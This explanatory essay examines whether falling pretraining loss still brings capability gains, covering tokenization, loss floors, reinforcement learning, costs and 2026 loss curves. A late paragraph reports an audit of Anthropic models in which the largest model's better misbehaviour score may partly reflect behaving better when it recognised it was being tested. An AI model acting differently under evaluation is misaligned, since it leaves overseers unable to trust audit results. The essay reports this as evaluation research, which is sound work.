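A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may distort its loss curve. Loss is an average per token, so dividing the same text into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss even when the predictions are equally good. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not be adjusted for this. If they aren't, GPT-4o was better than its loss suggests, and the change accounts for part of the flat stretch. It could not have caused the fall in loss in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its method again then.

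The philosopher Toby Ord suggests the curve's shape may be an artefact. The test text is code, and developers have trained recent models on more code, so their losses might fall on this text and not on others. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact unlikely but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Ivanov found some evidence against Ord's explanation in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Across 19 models that anyone can download, losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell closely together, and the choice of text barely changed the study's conclusions. Anthropic's curve is also evidence against an artefact, because an accident in OpenAI's test set would not make Anthropic's losses fall in the same year.

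A more basic problem is that Pachocki does not know the lowest possible loss on this text, according to *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026). The table shows how much this matters for measuring progress since GPT-4.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4's reducible loss | Reducible loss of the unreleased model | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.732 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.232 | 43% |
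| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.032 | 85% |

If the floor is zero, most of the possible improvement is still to come, but if it is 0.7, OpenAI has already made most of it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. This is an extrapolation, and a floor above 0.7 would make that range unreachable. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI's released models would enter the range in spring 2027, so the question may not stay open for long.

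The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, examined whether companies could use loss as a safety limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that a company could manipulate its model's loss. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite loss on ordinary text because it would give zero probability to tokens that occur there. Subtler changes, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, could raise the loss without any intent to cheat. These changes all make a model look worse than it is, which is a serious problem for a limit on loss but no reason to doubt a reported fall in loss.

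### Reinforcement learning at nearly constant loss

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

In this kind of training, a model learns from its own successful attempts at problems. Suppose a pretrained model has the knowledge to solve a certain type of equation but succeeds in only one attempt out of fifty. Reinforcement learning might raise that to forty out of fifty by teaching the model to write out its working, notice mistakes and try another approach. The pretraining loss doesn't reflect this improvement, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins.

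Larger pretraining also raised ability, but by less. GPT-4.5 scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. The reasoning model o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no visible change in loss. The difference fits Epoch AI's explanation of why OpenAI then chose a smaller run for GPT-5, and it explains why GPT-4.5 disappointed people who had already used o1 for five months.

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that capability scores began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

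Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the process for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give "sustained log-linear" improvement over thousands of steps, which means each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the previous effort. That is a good result for a training method, but the same kind of curve led people to speak of a pretraining wall.

It is unclear how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as making that knowledge accessible, which would make the two complementary. Larsen and colleagues are unsure, but think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

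### Whether lower loss still brings ability

No theory predicts how much ability a model should gain from a given fall in loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, but nobody could have calculated beforehand that this would happen at that loss.

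On particular tests, the relation between training compute and accuracy can be quite regular. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark results directly from the training budget. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tests. For example, if a model answers half the questions correctly, −ln(accuracy) is 0.693. If ten times the compute cuts this value by 30%, accuracy rises to about 62%, and the next two tenfold increases bring it to 71% and 79%. The gains shrink steadily, as they do for loss.

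*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports that individual models switch suddenly between copying patterns and applying general rules during pretraining, even while their loss falls smoothly. Some intermediate versions generalised better than the finished model. A model's loss could therefore fall slightly while a particular ability stays the same or gets worse.

The best estimate of how much lower loss contributes to capability comes from Ivanov's analysis of 19 downloadable models. They have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at constant loss was about 52%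 as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75%. The rest of the improvement was associated with lower loss. This is a correlation in a small sample, and companies that are good at pretraining may also be good at everything else. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to the leading private models.

OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster in 2026 than before, but METR found that its capability scores accelerated far less, 机器之心 reports. Sceptics could count this in their favour, since it shows that capability and loss don't move in a fixed proportion. But the earlier ratio of capability gains to falls in loss was never a good measure of what pretraining contributed, because most of those gains came from reinforcement learning while loss hardly moved.

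The evidence is clear enough to reject the claim that lower loss no longer improves ability at all. GPT-4.5 outscored GPT-4o without reasoning training, and the strongest models of 2026 have both the lowest losses and the highest scores. It is still unclear how much lower loss contributed to those scores.

### The case from cost

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think larger runs are a bad investment. With α at 0.05, a company that spent $1 billion on its last run would have to spend $10 billion to remove 11% of the reducible loss. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the company could get the same reduction for $1 billion by waiting about two years.

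Larger models generally cost more to run as well as to train, and the running costs grow with use. GPT-4.5's price was 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o, which suggests how large the difference in running costs can be, though OpenAI may have set the price partly to discourage use. Customers had little reason to pay it when a smaller reasoning model did better on difficult problems.

For OpenAI in 2025, the sceptics were right that a larger pretrained model was not the best use of compute. The company had one available but built its next main product with less compute. That decision depended on how much each method improved models for the same compute at the time, and reinforcement learning gave unusually large improvements because developers had only just begun to scale it. Once they have made the easy gains there, a larger pretrained model may again be the better use of compute.

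The argument from percentages has a weakness, because customers pay for what a model can do, not for lower loss. An 11% cut in loss could be worthless to a company whose chatbot already satisfies its users and worth billions to one whose model can now do a kind of research it couldn't do before. Waiting two years is a poor strategy if a rival doesn't wait. A company can also spread the cost of a large model by using it to train smaller ones, without offering the large one to every customer.

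Larger pretrained models may also behave better after later training. Anthropic gave four of its recent models the same later training and audited them for misbehaviour. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so its lower score may partly reflect better behaviour when it recognised that it was being tested.

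The new loss curves show that pretraining improved a great deal in 2026, but they are weaker evidence against the argument from cost than they seem. If most Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, much of that improvement came from making better use of moderate-sized runs. Nobody outside the companies yet knows how much a run ten times larger, with the same algorithms and text, would have added.

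### Applying the markers to each claim

The claim that loss has stopped falling has already failed, at least as people made it in 2024. Its supporters gave no value or date, but OpenAI's loss has since dropped well below GPT-4.5's. They mistook the company's priorities for a limit, because its losses were flat while it focused on reinforcement learning. Disk-drive heads similarly stopped improving at IBM once the company had decided to replace them. Developers could also lower loss through compute, text and algorithms, and gains from these multiply. Loss does have some floor that more compute could not move, but it is no use for forecasting until someone can estimate it.

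The claim that lower loss no longer makes models more capable applies to only one method of improving them. Reinforcement learning was already in use when the claim became popular, and it could have kept ability rising even if the claim had been true. No law of physics or mathematics determines how much ability a fall in loss should add, so only measurements can show whether the claim is true, and so far they count against it. A future version of the claim might still hold for particular skills. For example, once a model predicts its test text almost perfectly, lowering its loss on that text further would add little ability.

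The claim that larger runs are not worth their cost is the most likely of the three to hold, at least for a few years at a time. It resembles the limits on steam temperature and airliner speed, which lasted because going further cost more than buyers would pay. The incentive to exceed this limit is much stronger than it was for Concorde, since a slightly better model can win customers from every rival. But whether larger runs are worth their cost depends on factors that can change within months, such as the price of compute and the returns from reinforcement learning, so a judgment made in 2025 is weak evidence about 2027.

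Companies may also stop scaling up pretraining before the returns end. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to train models below certain loss levels until they can monitor them better, and Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks for safety reasons. If such limits spread, loss could level off even though larger runs would still be worth their cost.
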